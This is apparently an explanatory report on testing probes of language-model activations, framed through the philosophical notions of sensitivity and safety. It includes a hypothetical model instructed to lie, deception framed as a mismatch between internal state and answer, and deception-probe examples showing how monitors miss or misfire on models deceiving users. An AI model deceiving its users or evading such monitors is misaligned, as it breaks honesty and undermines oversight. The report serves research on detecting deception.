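# Testing whether a probe's reading of a model's internals is sensitive and safe

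## Background: probes, sensitivity and safety

A probe is a small classifier that reads some property from the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. The property might be grammatical, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, or more worrying, such as whether a statement is false. The probe's answer is often right, but it is harder to tell whether it is right for a good reason. Philosophers have worked for decades on a similar problem, which is how knowing something differs from merely happening to be correct about it. Two of their proposals are called sensitivity and safety. ("Safety" here means safety from error and is unrelated to AI safety.) Both concern what would have happened if things had been slightly different. This makes them well suited to experiments, because a researcher can rerun a neural network many times under altered conditions.

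### Activations and how to fit a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. At each layer, the network computes a new vector for every token position, using information from other positions (in most chatbots, only earlier ones). The vector at the last word of "The capital of France is Rome" can therefore reflect the whole sentence. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position for one input. In a large model, it has thousands of entries, and a single entry seldom corresponds to a concept a person could name.

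In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the idea of training classifiers on such vectors to two 2015 studies that used word embeddings (one fixed vector per word). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the practice flourished between 2016 and 2019, and that it identified many properties that can be found in activations, including syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. They add that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from finding these properties.

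Take a probe for falsehood. A researcher collects statements, labels each one true or false, runs them all through the network without changing the network's weights, and saves the activation from a chosen spot, say layer 20 at the last token of the statement. Call that vector h. The usual probe is linear, which means it computes a score

s = w·h + b

where w is a vector of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that false statements score high and true ones score low. Logistic regression, a common way of doing this, converts each score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities of the correct labels are as high as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far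 along that direction h lies. The researcher then settles on a threshold. A score above it gives the reading "false", and any other score gives the reading "true".

For example, let activations have two entries, with w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and a threshold of 0. The activation (1.2, 0.4) scores 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is above the threshold, so the reading is "false". The activation (0.3, 0.9) scores 0.6 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.8, which is below it, so the reading is "true".

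To grade the probe, the researcher applies it to held-out statements, which were not used in the fitting. Accuracy is the share of readings that match the labels. Another common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random positive case, here a false statement, scores above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and anything lower means the probe ranks cases backwards. Suppose three false statements score 1.5, 0.7 and −0.2, and three true ones score 0.1, −0.8 and −1.1. Eight of the nine possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is about 0.89, while accuracy at a threshold of 0 is four out of six. Adding 3 to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but puts all six statements above the threshold, so accuracy drops to a half. This matters for sensitivity and safety because a person who relies on a probe goes by its reading,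 which depends on the threshold. Even a probe with a high AUROC can give that person the wrong answer most of the time.

### What a high accuracy leaves open

If the probe gets 95 percent of held-out statements right, we can decode the property from these activations on data like the test data. People are often tempted to conclude much more than that.

One problem arises if the false statements in the data were written by adding "not" to true ones. A probe that detects only negation would then score as well as one that detects falsehood, even on held-out statements, because those were written the same way. The negation probe would, however, label the true statement "Paris is not in Spain" as false.

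A probe's accuracy can also come partly from what the probe itself learns, rather than from what the model represents. Belinkov reviews several studies in which classifiers decoded a fair amount of information even from networks with random weights, so an accuracy figure means little without a baseline. Hewitt and Liang proposed a sharper control in 2019. They replaced the labels with random ones, which a probe can only get right by memorising, and defined a probe's selectivity as its performance on the real task minus its performance on the random one. Linear probes tended to be selective while non-linear probes tended not to be, which suggests that some of the non-linear probes' accuracy came from memorised surface patterns. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, but they can still pick up "not", so using them doesn't solve the negation problem.

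A probe may find information that the network does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which the property of interest had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the models' task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models' activations. Belinkov treats this gap between what a probe finds and what the network uses as a main limitation of probing. It is a limitation if the aim is to explain the network's behaviour, but whether the reading is good is a separate issue, just as an outdoor thermometer can give an excellent reading whether or not the heating in the house responds to the weather.

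Accuracy is also an average, so it doesn't establish how reliable a particular reading is. A probe with a 5 percent error rate could make all its errors on cases like the one in question.

### Sensitivity and adherence

The classic example of being right by luck is Bertrand Russell's stopped clock, from 1948. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* retells it: someone looks at a clock that shows noon and believes that it is noon. It is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The person has a true belief and good reasons for it, but still doesn't know what time it is. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published cases of this kind that persuaded most philosophers that knowledge requires more than justified true belief, and philosophers began looking for what else it requires.

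Robert Nozick's candidate appeared in his book *Philosophical Explanations* in 1981. In the abridged version, Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, gives four conditions for a person S to know a proposition p:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, S would believe that p.

Condition 3 is the sensitivity condition. Philosophers usually analyze such "if it were" sentences using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. The closest worlds are those most like the actual one. On this account, which Nozick uses for illustration without committing to it, the belief is sensitive if S does not hold it in the closest worlds where p is false. For example, S may believe there is a tree in the garden. If there were no tree, the likely reason would be that nobody had planted one, and S would see a bare lawn.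 Perhaps S would still believe in the tree if S were a brain in a tank receiving fake sensations of one, but that world is too remote to count.

The stopped clock fails this test. If it had not been noon, the person would most likely have looked a few minutes earlier or later, and the hands would still have pointed to twelve.

Condition 4, called adherence, requires that S would still have believed p in slightly different circumstances where p was still true. This is a stronger requirement than p being true and S believing it. Nozick's example is a man floating in a tank whose brain the operators stimulate at will. They happen to give him the belief that he is floating in a tank. The belief is sensitive, because he wouldn't have it outside the tank. But it fails adherence, because the operators could just as well have given him some other belief while he floated there. Nozick also uses a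 case of Gilbert Harman's, in which newspapers report a dictator's death and then falsely deny it. One man misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. His belief also fails adherence, because if he had seen the denials he would have believed them, like everyone else.

A probe fails adherence when its reading of a false statement is "false" but would have been "true" after a trivial change of wording that left the statement just as false. Adherence is easy to satisfy on its own, so it is worth something only alongside sensitivity. A stopped clock shows noon whenever it is noon, as long as its hands stay put, and a probe that returned "false" for every input would satisfy adherence for every false statement.

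Statisticians and Nozick use "sensitivity" differently. In statistics, it is the share of cases with a property that a test correctly flags, which machine-learning researchers call recall. Recall is much closer to Nozick's adherence. His sensitivity concerns cases where the property is absent and the test should not flag them.

### Safety

Ernest Sosa proposed replacing sensitivity with safety, which reverses the direction of the conditional. *Knowledge Under Threat* (Bogardus 2012) collects the main wordings. In Sosa's 1999 wording, a belief is safe if S would not easily hold it without its being true. Sosa also put it as a conditional (if S were to believe that p, p would be true), and Bogardus points out that it isn't obvious the two formulations are equivalent. On Sosa's reading, the conditional requires the belief to be true in every close world where S holds it.

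In Timothy Williamson's version, a person who knows "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". He allows no exceptions either, and his condition covers more cases than Sosa's, because a false belief in a similar proposition, reached on a similar basis, can also prevent knowledge. But Williamson holds that deciding which cases are similar enough requires drawing on one's judgement about whether the person knows. As Bogardus observes, this rules out counterexamples in advance. That may be reasonable for a philosopher who never set out to define knowledge in other terms, but an experimenter can't take the same position, because a test is worthless if its result determines which cases it includes.

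Duncan Pritchard's 2005 formulation is more lenient. It requires the belief to be true in nearly all, if not all, of the nearby worlds where the person forms it in the same way. He later ruled out any error in the closest worlds but still tolerated some in worlds a little further out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this difference in strictness to his account of luck, on which someone whom a sniper's bullet misses by a centimetre is luckier than someone whom it misses by a metre.

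How much tolerance to allow depends partly on how often a probe is used. Williamson argues that if a man is safe from being shot by X, by Y, by Z and by anyone else, then he is safe from being shot, and that this obviously valid inference fails if "safe" only means "at small risk", because small risks add up. Similarly, if a probe has a one in a thousand chance of error on each reading, and the errors are independent, it has about a 63 percent chance of at least one error in a thousand readings. Pritchard's tolerance is therefore easier to accept for someone who consults a probe once than for someone who runs it all day.

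The stopped clock fails safety in every version. Zhao's *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* compares it with a working clock. If the clock works, it is noon in every nearby world where the person looks and comes to believe it is noon. If the clock has stopped, the person in some nearby worlds looks a minute earlier, forms the same belief and is wrong.

Safety and sensitivity are hard to apply to statements that couldn't have been false. In an example of Pritchard's, someone works out 12 × 13 on a broken calculator that produces random digits, and the display happens to show 156. Since 12 × 13 is 156 in every possible world, the belief is never false, so it counts as safe if the definition covers only that one proposition. Sensitivity doesn't help, because there is no world where the proposition is false in which to test the belief. To fix the definition of safety, Pritchard counts every belief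 the person might have formed on the same basis, including the belief that the answer is 157. Zhao objects that no existing account of which beliefs to count gets all the cases right.

Truth probes face this problem because people often test them on arithmetic. A fairly natural solution is to treat the probe's user as believing something like "the statement the network has just processed is true". Even if that statement was a piece of arithmetic, somebody could easily have typed in a different one, so whether the processed statement is true can vary even though the facts of arithmetic don't. The experimenter still has to decide which other inputs count as easy alternatives and defend that choice.

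### Why neither condition contains the other

Let p be a proposition and B(p) mean "S believes that p". Sensitivity is the condition "if not-p, then not-B(p)", and safety, in Sosa's conditional form, is "if B(p), then p". In ordinary logic these would be contrapositives of each other, so they would always be true or false together.

A conditional about what would have happened can be true even when its contrapositive is false. In an example from David Lewis, Olga went to a party and would have gone whoever else was there, while Boris wanted to go but stayed away only to avoid her. "If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone" is then true. The contrapositive, "If Olga had not gone, Boris would still not have gone", is false, because he would have gone if she weren't there. We judge the first conditional by alternatives in which Boris goes, and the second by alternatives in which Olga stays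 home.

The same thing happens with belief, as a crude picture of distances shows. Each possible world lies at some distance from the actual one, and a world counts as nearby if its distance is at most r. The closest worlds where p is false are at distance d. Sensitivity depends only on what S believes in those worlds, while safety, in its strict form, depends on every world within r.

If d is greater than r, then p is true in all the nearby worlds, S cannot believe it falsely in any of them, and the belief is safe however S came by it. Sensitivity can still fail, out at d. If d is r or less, a safe belief has to be sensitive as well, because the closest worlds where p is false are themselves nearby and safety already excludes a false belief there. But a sensitive belief need not be safe, since S may avoid the error at d and commit it slightly further out. (The picture assumes a single measure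 of distance for both conditions. The philosopher John Hawthorne, for one, denies that closeness for the purposes of safety is the similarity that governs ordinary counterfactuals. Pritchard's tolerance for the odd error also loosens the link between safety and sensitivity.)

In Sosa's rubbish chute case, d is greater than r. A man drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his building, which he knows to be well maintained, and believes that the bag will soon be in the basement. He would have believed this even if the bag had snagged on the way down, so his belief is not sensitive. But bags hardly ever snag in this chute, and if no world with a snag is nearby, the belief is safe. Most people would say that he knows where his rubbish is. Comesaña, in *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases*, gives a similar case from Jonathan Vogel, in which someone leaves a glass of iced water outdoors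 at noon in July in Tucson and two hours later knows, without looking, that the ice has melted. Examples like these led most philosophers to give up sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge.

Safety is less convincing as a test for probes. The man at least has a reason to trust the chute. Suppose a probe returns "true" for every input, and the model it is attached to is very unlikely to be given a false statement. Every reading is then safe, but only because of the inputs. We can discover that the probe always returns "true" only by checking what it returns when the statement is false, however remote that possibility is.

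When d falls within r, a belief can instead be sensitive but unsafe. In one of Alvin Goldman's examples, Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer, which happens to show the correct 38°C, and she believes it. In the closest world where her temperature is something else, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief is sensitive. In another close world, she believes the thermometer and is wrong, so her actual belief is unsafe. The example is slightly contrived, since her belief passes the sensitivity condition only because of the distraction, whereas a probe always returns a reading.

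The fake barn case illustrates the same point without the interruption. Henry is driving through countryside full of papier-mâché barns and looks at a real one. Nozick says that Henry's belief is not sensitive, because if the object weren't a barn, it would be, or might be, a fake, and he would still believe it was a barn. But suppose this spot could only have held a real barn or nothing. Then the closest alternative is an empty field, which Henry would not mistake for a barn, so his belief is sensitive. It is still unsafe, because he could easily have been looking at the fake in the next field. A truth probe could be sensitive but unsafe in the same way if its reading changed correctly when someone replaced "Rome" with "Paris", but failed to change when someone made the statement true by adding "not". Testing a single well-chosen alternative may show that a reading is sensitive but miss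 an error in a very similar case.

### Holding the method fixed

Both conditions need one more clause, as Nozick shows with the example of a grandmother who sees her grandson on a visit and believes that he is well. If he had been ill or dead, the family would have told her he was well to spare her the upset, and she would still have believed it. Her belief therefore fails the sensitivity condition as it stands, yet she plainly knows he is well, because she is looking at him. The trouble is that the imagined alternative changes both the grandson's health and the way she finds out about it.

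Nozick's remedy was to hold the method fixed. Baumann (2008), in *Is Knowledge Safe?*, states the amended sensitivity condition roughly as follows: if p were false and S used method M to settle whether p, S would not come to believe, by way of M, that p. The same change applies to adherence and to safety, which then requires that if S were to believe that p by way of M, p would be true. With looking held fixed as the method, the grandmother's belief is sensitive as long as a sick grandson would not have looked well to her.

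Philosophers have trouble specifying a person's method. If the description is too broad, such as "eyesight", mistakes made in fog count against what someone sees up close on a clear day. If it is so narrow that it covers only the case at hand, every true belief counts as safe. A probe's method is easier to specify because one can write down its weights w and b, layer, token position and threshold. The position is best stated as a rule, such as "the last token of the statement", so that it still picks out the right token when a rewritten statement is longer. The network must also stay the same, since w was fitted to that network's activations and has no particular meaning for another's.

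Each item is on the list because changing it changes which instrument gives the reading. Refitting the probe is a mistake for the same reason. Suppose a researcher rewrites a set of statements so that the true ones become false and the false ones true, then trains a new probe that separates them very well. This shows that some probe can tell the rewritten statements apart, but not what the original probe, which somebody was relying on, would have returned. Like the grandmother's family, the researcher has changed the source of the belief along with the fact. The test needs a frozen probe, meaning one whose weights and threshold stay the same across conditions.

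None of this requires sensitivity or safety to be part of the correct theory of knowledge. Comesaña recounts how Sosa stopped treating safety as a requirement. In Sosa's later example, a person looks at a red surface in white light, but a jokester who controls the display could even more easily have shown a white surface in red light. Sosa says the person plausibly does know the surface is red. Bogardus and Baumann offer other counterexamples, and both conclude that knowledge need not be safe. Whether or not they are right, someone who relies on an instrument has reason to care whether its reading could easily have been wrong, and what would have made it wrong.

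In all of these conditions, the believer is the person who reads the probe. Nozick's phrase "S believes p by way of method M" then means that this person accepts the reading because the probe gave it. The network doesn't have to know or believe anything, just as Mary's body doesn't have to know that its temperature is 38°C.

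## Stating the claim and the two conditions in measurable terms

A person who accepts a probe's reading comes to believe something, and nobody can test that belief without first settling what it is. Suppose a probe returns "false" for a statement. The person might conclude that the statement is false, that the network holds it to be false, or that the network is about to answer that it is false. These are claims about the world, the network's state and the network's answer, and a reading can be right about one of them and wrong about another. (To say that a network "holds" a statement true means here that it has an internal state that works roughly as a belief does in a person. Some researchers doubt that any network has one.)

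For example, suppose a small language model has learned the common mistake that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A user enters "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and asks whether this is true. The capital is Canberra, but the model represents the statement as true and answers "true". A probe that returns "false" is right about the world but wrong about the model's state and its answer. Now suppose we instruct the model to lie. It still represents the statement as true but answers "false", so the same reading is wrong only about the state. We need both runs to separate the claims about the world, the state and the answer, because with only two possible values, at least two of the three must agree in any single run.

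The model's answer in the second run is correct but deceptive, because it is the opposite of what the model represents as true. Deception is therefore a mismatch between the model's internal state and its answer, and a probe that is excellent at detecting false statements could miss it entirely.

The choice of claim also determines what "had things been different" means. If Sydney had been the capital of Australia, people would have written different text about it, and training on that text would have produced a different network, which the frozen probe might not fit. If the capital changed but the network did not, the activations and the probe's reading would stay the same, so every probe would fail the test. For a claim about the world, the alternative therefore has to be a different statement entered into the same network, as it was for arithmetic.

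To test a claim about the state, we need to change what the model holds about Sydney while keeping its weights fixed. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that a model may temporarily update its beliefs on information in its prompt, so placing a passage about Canberra before the statement might be enough. But the passage might also leave the state unchanged. A claim about the answer is the easiest to test, because the researcher can change the instructions, let the model finish and check its answer.

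### What it takes for a network to hold something true

Labels for what is true in the world come from reference books, and labels for what a model answers come from running it. No comparable source records what the model represents as true, though several philosophers have tried to say what would count as evidence of it.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks what it takes for a network's activations to represent a property Z, such as a word's part of speech, and proposes three criteria:

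- **Information:** the activations, taken across the inputs of some task, carry information about Z.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent Z for some input.

Harding draws these criteria from existing philosophy and treats them as building blocks for a theory of representation, rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions. The paper's main contribution is an experimental test for each criterion.

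The test for Information is whether someone can find a probe whose average loss on held-out inputs is low enough. Loss here means cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe assigns less probability to the correct label. The justification comes from mutual information, which measures how much an activation h reduces uncertainty about Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before h is known, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. No probe's expected loss can be lower than H(Z | h), so the activations carry at least H(Z) minus that loss in information about Z. If half the statements are true and half are false, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about truth. Harding points out that this concerns the whole pattern of activations. A single vector has no mutual information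 with anything, since it doesn't vary. Sensitivity concerns a single reading, so activations can meet the Information criterion even when that reading is insensitive.

To test Use, Harding would alter an activation so that every plausible probe for Z becomes less certain, while probes for other properties return roughly what they did before. If the network was using the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits Z. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If removing the information about singular and plural moves both to 50 percent, that is evidence of use. A switch to 99 percent "was" would not be evidence of use, even if the output is worse, because "was" is also singular.

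Harding illustrates Misrepresentation with BERT, a language model from 2018. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher alters the activation so that part-of-speech probes return "noun", again leaving other properties alone. If BERT now assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the suspicion was right, and a probe that returned "verb" before the alteration was correctly reporting how BERT represented the word, even though "waltzes" is a noun in that sentence.

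Claims about the state can differ from claims about the world only if there is some such room for error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that p only if p is true. If representing p always required carrying that information, no state could misrepresent anything, and the model in the Sydney example could not hold a false statement to be true.

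Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, nevertheless rejects Misrepresentation as a criterion. Harding includes it because misrepresentation should help explain a network's failures. Yetman replies that someone who reads an accurate map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways can manage well with a map that is right only about them. Success and failure thus depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on whether it is correct. Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task, when a map that explains one journey across the city should help explain others.

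These objections cause more trouble for Harding's test than for the idea that a representation can be wrong, since the bad map is still inaccurate. Harding's test looks for better output, which we can judge only if we know what goal the output serves. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that true beliefs would help a deceptive model deceive just as they would help an honest one inform. Correcting a deceptive model's internal state could therefore make its answers less truthful.

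Herrmann and Levinstein write specifically about truth, and propose four standards for a representation to count as belief-like, each of which it should meet to some degree. Accuracy requires the beliefs that a probe decodes to be mostly true on questions the network should be able to answer. Coherence requires them to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a statement is reworded. Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Use requires the network to rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it computes its output.

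Coherence comes closest to this report's two conditions. It requires the reading to change when a "not" reverses a statement's truth, which is a case of sensitivity, and to stay the same when the statement is merely reworded, which is a case of adherence. In earlier work, the same authors found that one set of probes dropped from over 80 percent accuracy to between 40 and 60 percent once the data included negated statements. Coherence can also be tested without knowing the right answers. We don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but "it is even" and "it is odd" should get opposite readings. However, a probe for what most Westerners believe could be as coherent as a probe for truth, so coherence can't show which one the researcher has found.

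*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) identifies a different weakness of accuracy. Researchers label a probe's training statements according to what people know, then describe the probe as reading what the network knows. The paper's example is "The city of Bissau is in Congo". This is false, but the network may never have encountered Bissau in training, in which case it would not represent the statement as either true or false. A probe that returned "false" would then match the label but misdescribe the network.

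To study this third possibility, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented names for places, medicines and words that no network could have learned about, and wrote statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes fitted only to true and false statements often confidently classified the invented ones as true or false, even though these probes could abstain. A probe fitted to all three classes did better. This is good evidence that two-way probes give readings even when the network holds nothing for them to read. The experiment doesn't solve the labelling problem, because the "true" and "false" labels in the new datasets still come from databases and dictionaries, and only the "neither" label rests on an argument about what the network could have learned.

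Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that fitting a probe requires knowing the facts, which is manageable for a board game such as Othello but much harder in realistic settings. To test a claim about the network's state, a researcher could ask the network about each statement in several wordings, without instructing it to mislead, and keep only the statements it answers consistently. This assumes that the network's answers to plain questions reflect its state, which would be a poor assumption for a model that lies even when asked plainly. If the claim is about the world instead, the reference-book labels are the right ones.

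### The two conditions as rates

Let x be an input, z(x) the actual value of property Z for that input, and r(x) the frozen probe's reading. The value of z(x) depends on what the claim is about. In the Sydney example, it is "false" if the claim is about the world and "true" if the claim is about the network's state.

To test sensitivity, pair x with a counterfactual input x′, which is x rewritten so that the property changes and as little else as possible does. A correct reading r(x) passes if r(x′) is different. Over many pairs, this gives

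flip rate = (pairs in which r(x′) differs from r(x)) / (pairs in which r(x) is correct)

where the top line counts only pairs that also appear in the bottom line. The restriction to correct readings matters because a probe that called every false statement "true" and every true one "false" would otherwise have a perfect flip rate. It is also best to report a separate rate for each reading. A probe might almost always change from "false" to "true" when it should, and often fail to change from "true" to "false".

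To test safety, declare a set N(x) of nearby cases that the same method could easily have been judging instead. Then

error rate = (cases in N(x) where the probe gives the reading r(x) and it is false) / (cases in N(x) where the probe gives the reading r(x))

The strict version of safety requires this to be zero, and a tolerant version requires it to be below a small threshold. The experimenter should fix the set and the threshold before looking at any results. This formula follows Sosa's wording, which is about one belief. Williamson and Pritchard also count false beliefs in similar propositions, so a formula that followed either of them would count wrong readings of either kind and divide by the size of the whole set.

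Suppose a probe correctly returns "false" for 180 statements like "The capital of France is Rome". To test sensitivity, a researcher makes each statement true by changing the city, and the reading changes for 162 of them, a flip rate of 90 percent. To test whether the reading on the Rome statement is safe, the researcher specifies 60 nearby statements, including ones with other cities, other wordings and negations. The probe returns "false" for 25 of these, but 4 of the 25 are true, an error rate of 16 percent. All four might be negations such as "The capital of France is not Rome", which the sensitivity test left out because it only swapped cities.

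### How they compare with familiar rates

People who evaluate detectors already use rates that look similar to these. Take a probe for deception that returns either an alarm or an all-clear. Which familiar rate corresponds to which condition depends on the reading:

| Reading | Sensitivity resembles | Safety resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | a low false positive rate (few honest cases set off the alarm) | precision (the share of alarms that are correct) |
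| All-clear | recall (the share of deceptive cases that set off the alarm) | negative predictive value (the share of all-clears that are correct) |

An alarm is sensitive if the probe would not have raised it had the model been honest, so the relevant mistakes are false alarms. An all-clear is sensitive if the probe would have raised an alarm had the model been deceptive, so the relevant mistakes are misses. Recall, which statisticians also call "sensitivity", is therefore close to Nozick's sensitivity for an all-clear but closer to adherence for an alarm.

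These are only analogies, because a frequency over a dataset doesn't establish what would happen in the nearest alternative to a particular case. Suppose a probe raises false alarms on 1 percent of honest cases, and these are exactly the honest cases in which the model is writing dialogue for a dishonest character. The probe then flags an answer in which the model deceived the user while writing such dialogue. Had the model been honest, it would still have been writing the dialogue, and the probe would still have raised the alarm. The reading is therefore insensitive, even though the false positive rate is 1 percent. Conversely, a probe with a high false positive rate can give sensitive readings on the kinds of case it handles well.

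Precision differs from safety in the same way, because it depends on the whole dataset while safety depends on the cases close to the one being judged. Matched pairs and declared sets bring the measurement closer to the philosophical condition, but they still produce a frequency. A flip rate of 90 percent is evidence that a single reading is sensitive, but it doesn't make that reading "90 percent sensitive". The strength of the evidence depends on how closely the case resembles the tested ones and on whether each rewritten input is a plausible nearest alternative.

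### Roush's version in probabilities

Sherrilyn Roush, a philosopher who revived Nozick's approach, would do without nearest alternatives altogether. Writing b(p) for "S believes that p", Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, replaces his two conditionals with

P(not-b(p) | not-p) > s

P(b(p) | p) > t

The upper line is sensitivity, which means that if p is false, S probably doesn't believe it. The lower line is adherence, which means that if p is true, S probably does believe it. The thresholds s and t depend on how bad each kind of error is for whoever is judging S. Roush's 2005 book *Tracking Truth* sets both at 0.95, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

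Roush argues for using probability instead of similarity because similarity picks out the wrong alternatives. If a freak cosmic ray vaporised a tree and then sat in its place, looking exactly like a tree, that world would be physically much more like ours than one in which landscapers arrived with a truck and hauled the tree away. But the ray is so improbable that we don't think its possibility stops anyone from knowing that there is a tree in front of them. Conditional probabilities count every way for p to be false, weighted by how likely it is.

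For an alarm, P(not-b(p) | not-p) is one minus the false positive rate, and P(b(p) | p) is recall. On Roush's version, these rates are therefore more than analogies, provided that the researcher measures them on inputs whose frequencies roughly match those in actual use. Roush describes these simple conditional probabilities as schematic, and the full theory applies the conditions to whole sets of probability functions. Roush's approach is attractive for probes because likely inputs are much easier to collect than nearest possible worlds.

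The probe that always raises a false alarm when the model writes for a dishonest character passes with s at 0.95, because those cases are rare. That is a fair judgement of the probe as a whole, but it can mislead when applied to an individual reading. Someone who already knows the model is writing for such a character needs the probability among those cases, where the false positive rate is 100 percent.

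Weatherson (2006), in *Tracking the Evidence*, objects that Roush's theory makes knowledge much too easy to get, particularly of complex propositions, because it says we know whatever we track and whatever follows from that. He suggests that tracking might work better as part of a theory of evidence. That is enough for testing a probe, because the user wants to know how far to rely on a reading, whether or not the resulting belief counts as knowledge.

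### Why the base rate matters

Suppose a deception probe has a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, and the model deceives in 1 of every 1,000 cases. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are deceptive, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 8.7 percent, are correct. If the model deceives in 1 of every 10 cases, the same probe flags 9,500 of 10,000 deceptive cases and 900 of 90,000 honest ones, and about 91 percent of its alarms are correct. In general, if π is the share of cases that are deceptive, R the recall and F the false positive rate,

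precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

With both thresholds at 0.9, this probe meets Roush's conditions at either rate of deception, because neither condition depends on how common deception is. But at the lower rate, more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. A correct alarm can therefore be sensitive in Roush's sense but still be unsafe, if the nearby cases are a fair sample of ordinary use. The person who receives a correct alarm cannot tell it from a false one.

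A researcher who tests the probe on equal numbers of honest and deceptive cases can easily overlook how many alarms would be false when deception is rare, since about 99 percent of the alarms in that test would be correct. An error rate for alarms means little unless the researcher also states how many of the nearby cases are deceptive. If deception occurs once in a thousand cases, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent, with no loss of recall, for about 90 percent of alarms to be correct.

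A probe's all-clears can be right almost every time even if the probe cannot detect deception. If deception occurs once in a thousand cases, a probe that always returns "clear" is right 99.9 percent of the time. The working probe makes 1,004 mistakes in 100,000 cases, so it is right less often, about 99.0 percent of the time. But the constant probe's flip rate is zero, because it would have returned "clear" whatever the model had done.

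Roush (2020), in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, discusses a close parallel from Jonathan Adler. One in a thousand of a factory's widgets is defective. Smith ignores the defect detector and approves every widget, while Jones uses the detector, which errs 0.3 percent of the time. In a million widgets, Smith makes fewer mistakes but lets all 1,000 defective ones through, whereas Jones lets through only about 3 but wrongly rejects nearly 3,000 good ones. If the widgets are can openers, the factory may prefer Smith's method, but if they are masks for health workers, the defective ones could kill someone.

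Roush then makes the comparison stricter by imagining an inspector whose detector errs once in a thousand times and who has no idea how common defects are, so starts from even odds. If this inspector approves a widget, the probability that it is good is 99.9 percent, the same as for Smith. But the probability of approval given a defective widget is 100 percent for Smith and 0.1 percent for the inspector with the detector. We therefore couldn't tell the two apart by checking only how often their approvals are right.

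The difference also matters when circumstances change. If half the widgets in a batch of 10,000 are defective, Smith is wrong 5,000 times and the detector about 10 times. Likewise, if a model began deceiving its users in half of all cases, half of the constant probe's all-clears would be wrong, and its readings would not show the change.

### Statements that could not have been false

Sensitivity is no easier to apply to arithmetic when stated as a probability. "Had 7 + 5 not been 12" still doesn't describe an ordinary alternative, and P(not-b(p) | not-p) is undefined when not-p has a probability of zero. This problem is limited to claims about the world, because facts about the network, such as whether it holds "7 + 5 = 12" true and whether it will say so, could have been different.

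Roush proposes that to know a logical truth is to have beliefs that respond properly to one another. To know that q implies p, a person must be likely to believe p if they believe q, and unlikely to believe q if they don't believe p. To know a logical truth that isn't itself an implication, they must be disposed to believe it whatever else they believe. These requirements work reasonably well for people because people don't believe everything, but a probe that returned "true" for every statement would meet both. It would never return "true" for q and "false" for p, and it would return "true" for "7 + 5 = 12" whatever it returned for anything else.

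It is again better to test a probe on other statements that the same method would classify, such as "7 + 5 = 13". The flip rate then comes from pairs of correct and incorrect sums, and the error rate comes from a declared family of correct and incorrect sums that the probe might be given.

The choice of wrong sums affects which flawed probes pass the test. If every wrong total is off by one, a probe that has learned only whether the total should be odd or even will flip on every pair, but it will also return "true" for "7 + 5 = 14". If every wrong total is off by a hundred, a probe that has learned only the rough size of the answer will also flip on every pair, but it will miss the error in "7 + 5 = 13". Similarity between possible worlds can't settle which of these totals is nearest to 12, so the family of wrong sums has to come from how people will use the probe. For a probe that checks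 invoices, the family should contain errors that occur on invoices, such as a forgotten carry or two swapped digits.

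## Testing sensitivity with counterfactual inputs

A flip rate depends on the rewritten inputs as much as on the probe. If a rewrite changes an input's length or layout along with the property, the reading may change because of the length or layout, which would make a useless probe look sensitive. Most of the work in this kind of test is therefore designing the pairs of original and rewritten inputs.

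### The procedure

The test has five steps:

1. List the cues that travel with the property in the probe's training data. A cue is anything else that tends to differ between the two classes, such as length, layout, topic or the word "not".
2. Rewrite each input so that the property changes and the cues stay the same.
3. Add controls, in which a cue changes and the property stays the same.
4. Run the frozen probe on every version.
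5. Report how often the reading changed, separately for each starting reading and for the controls.

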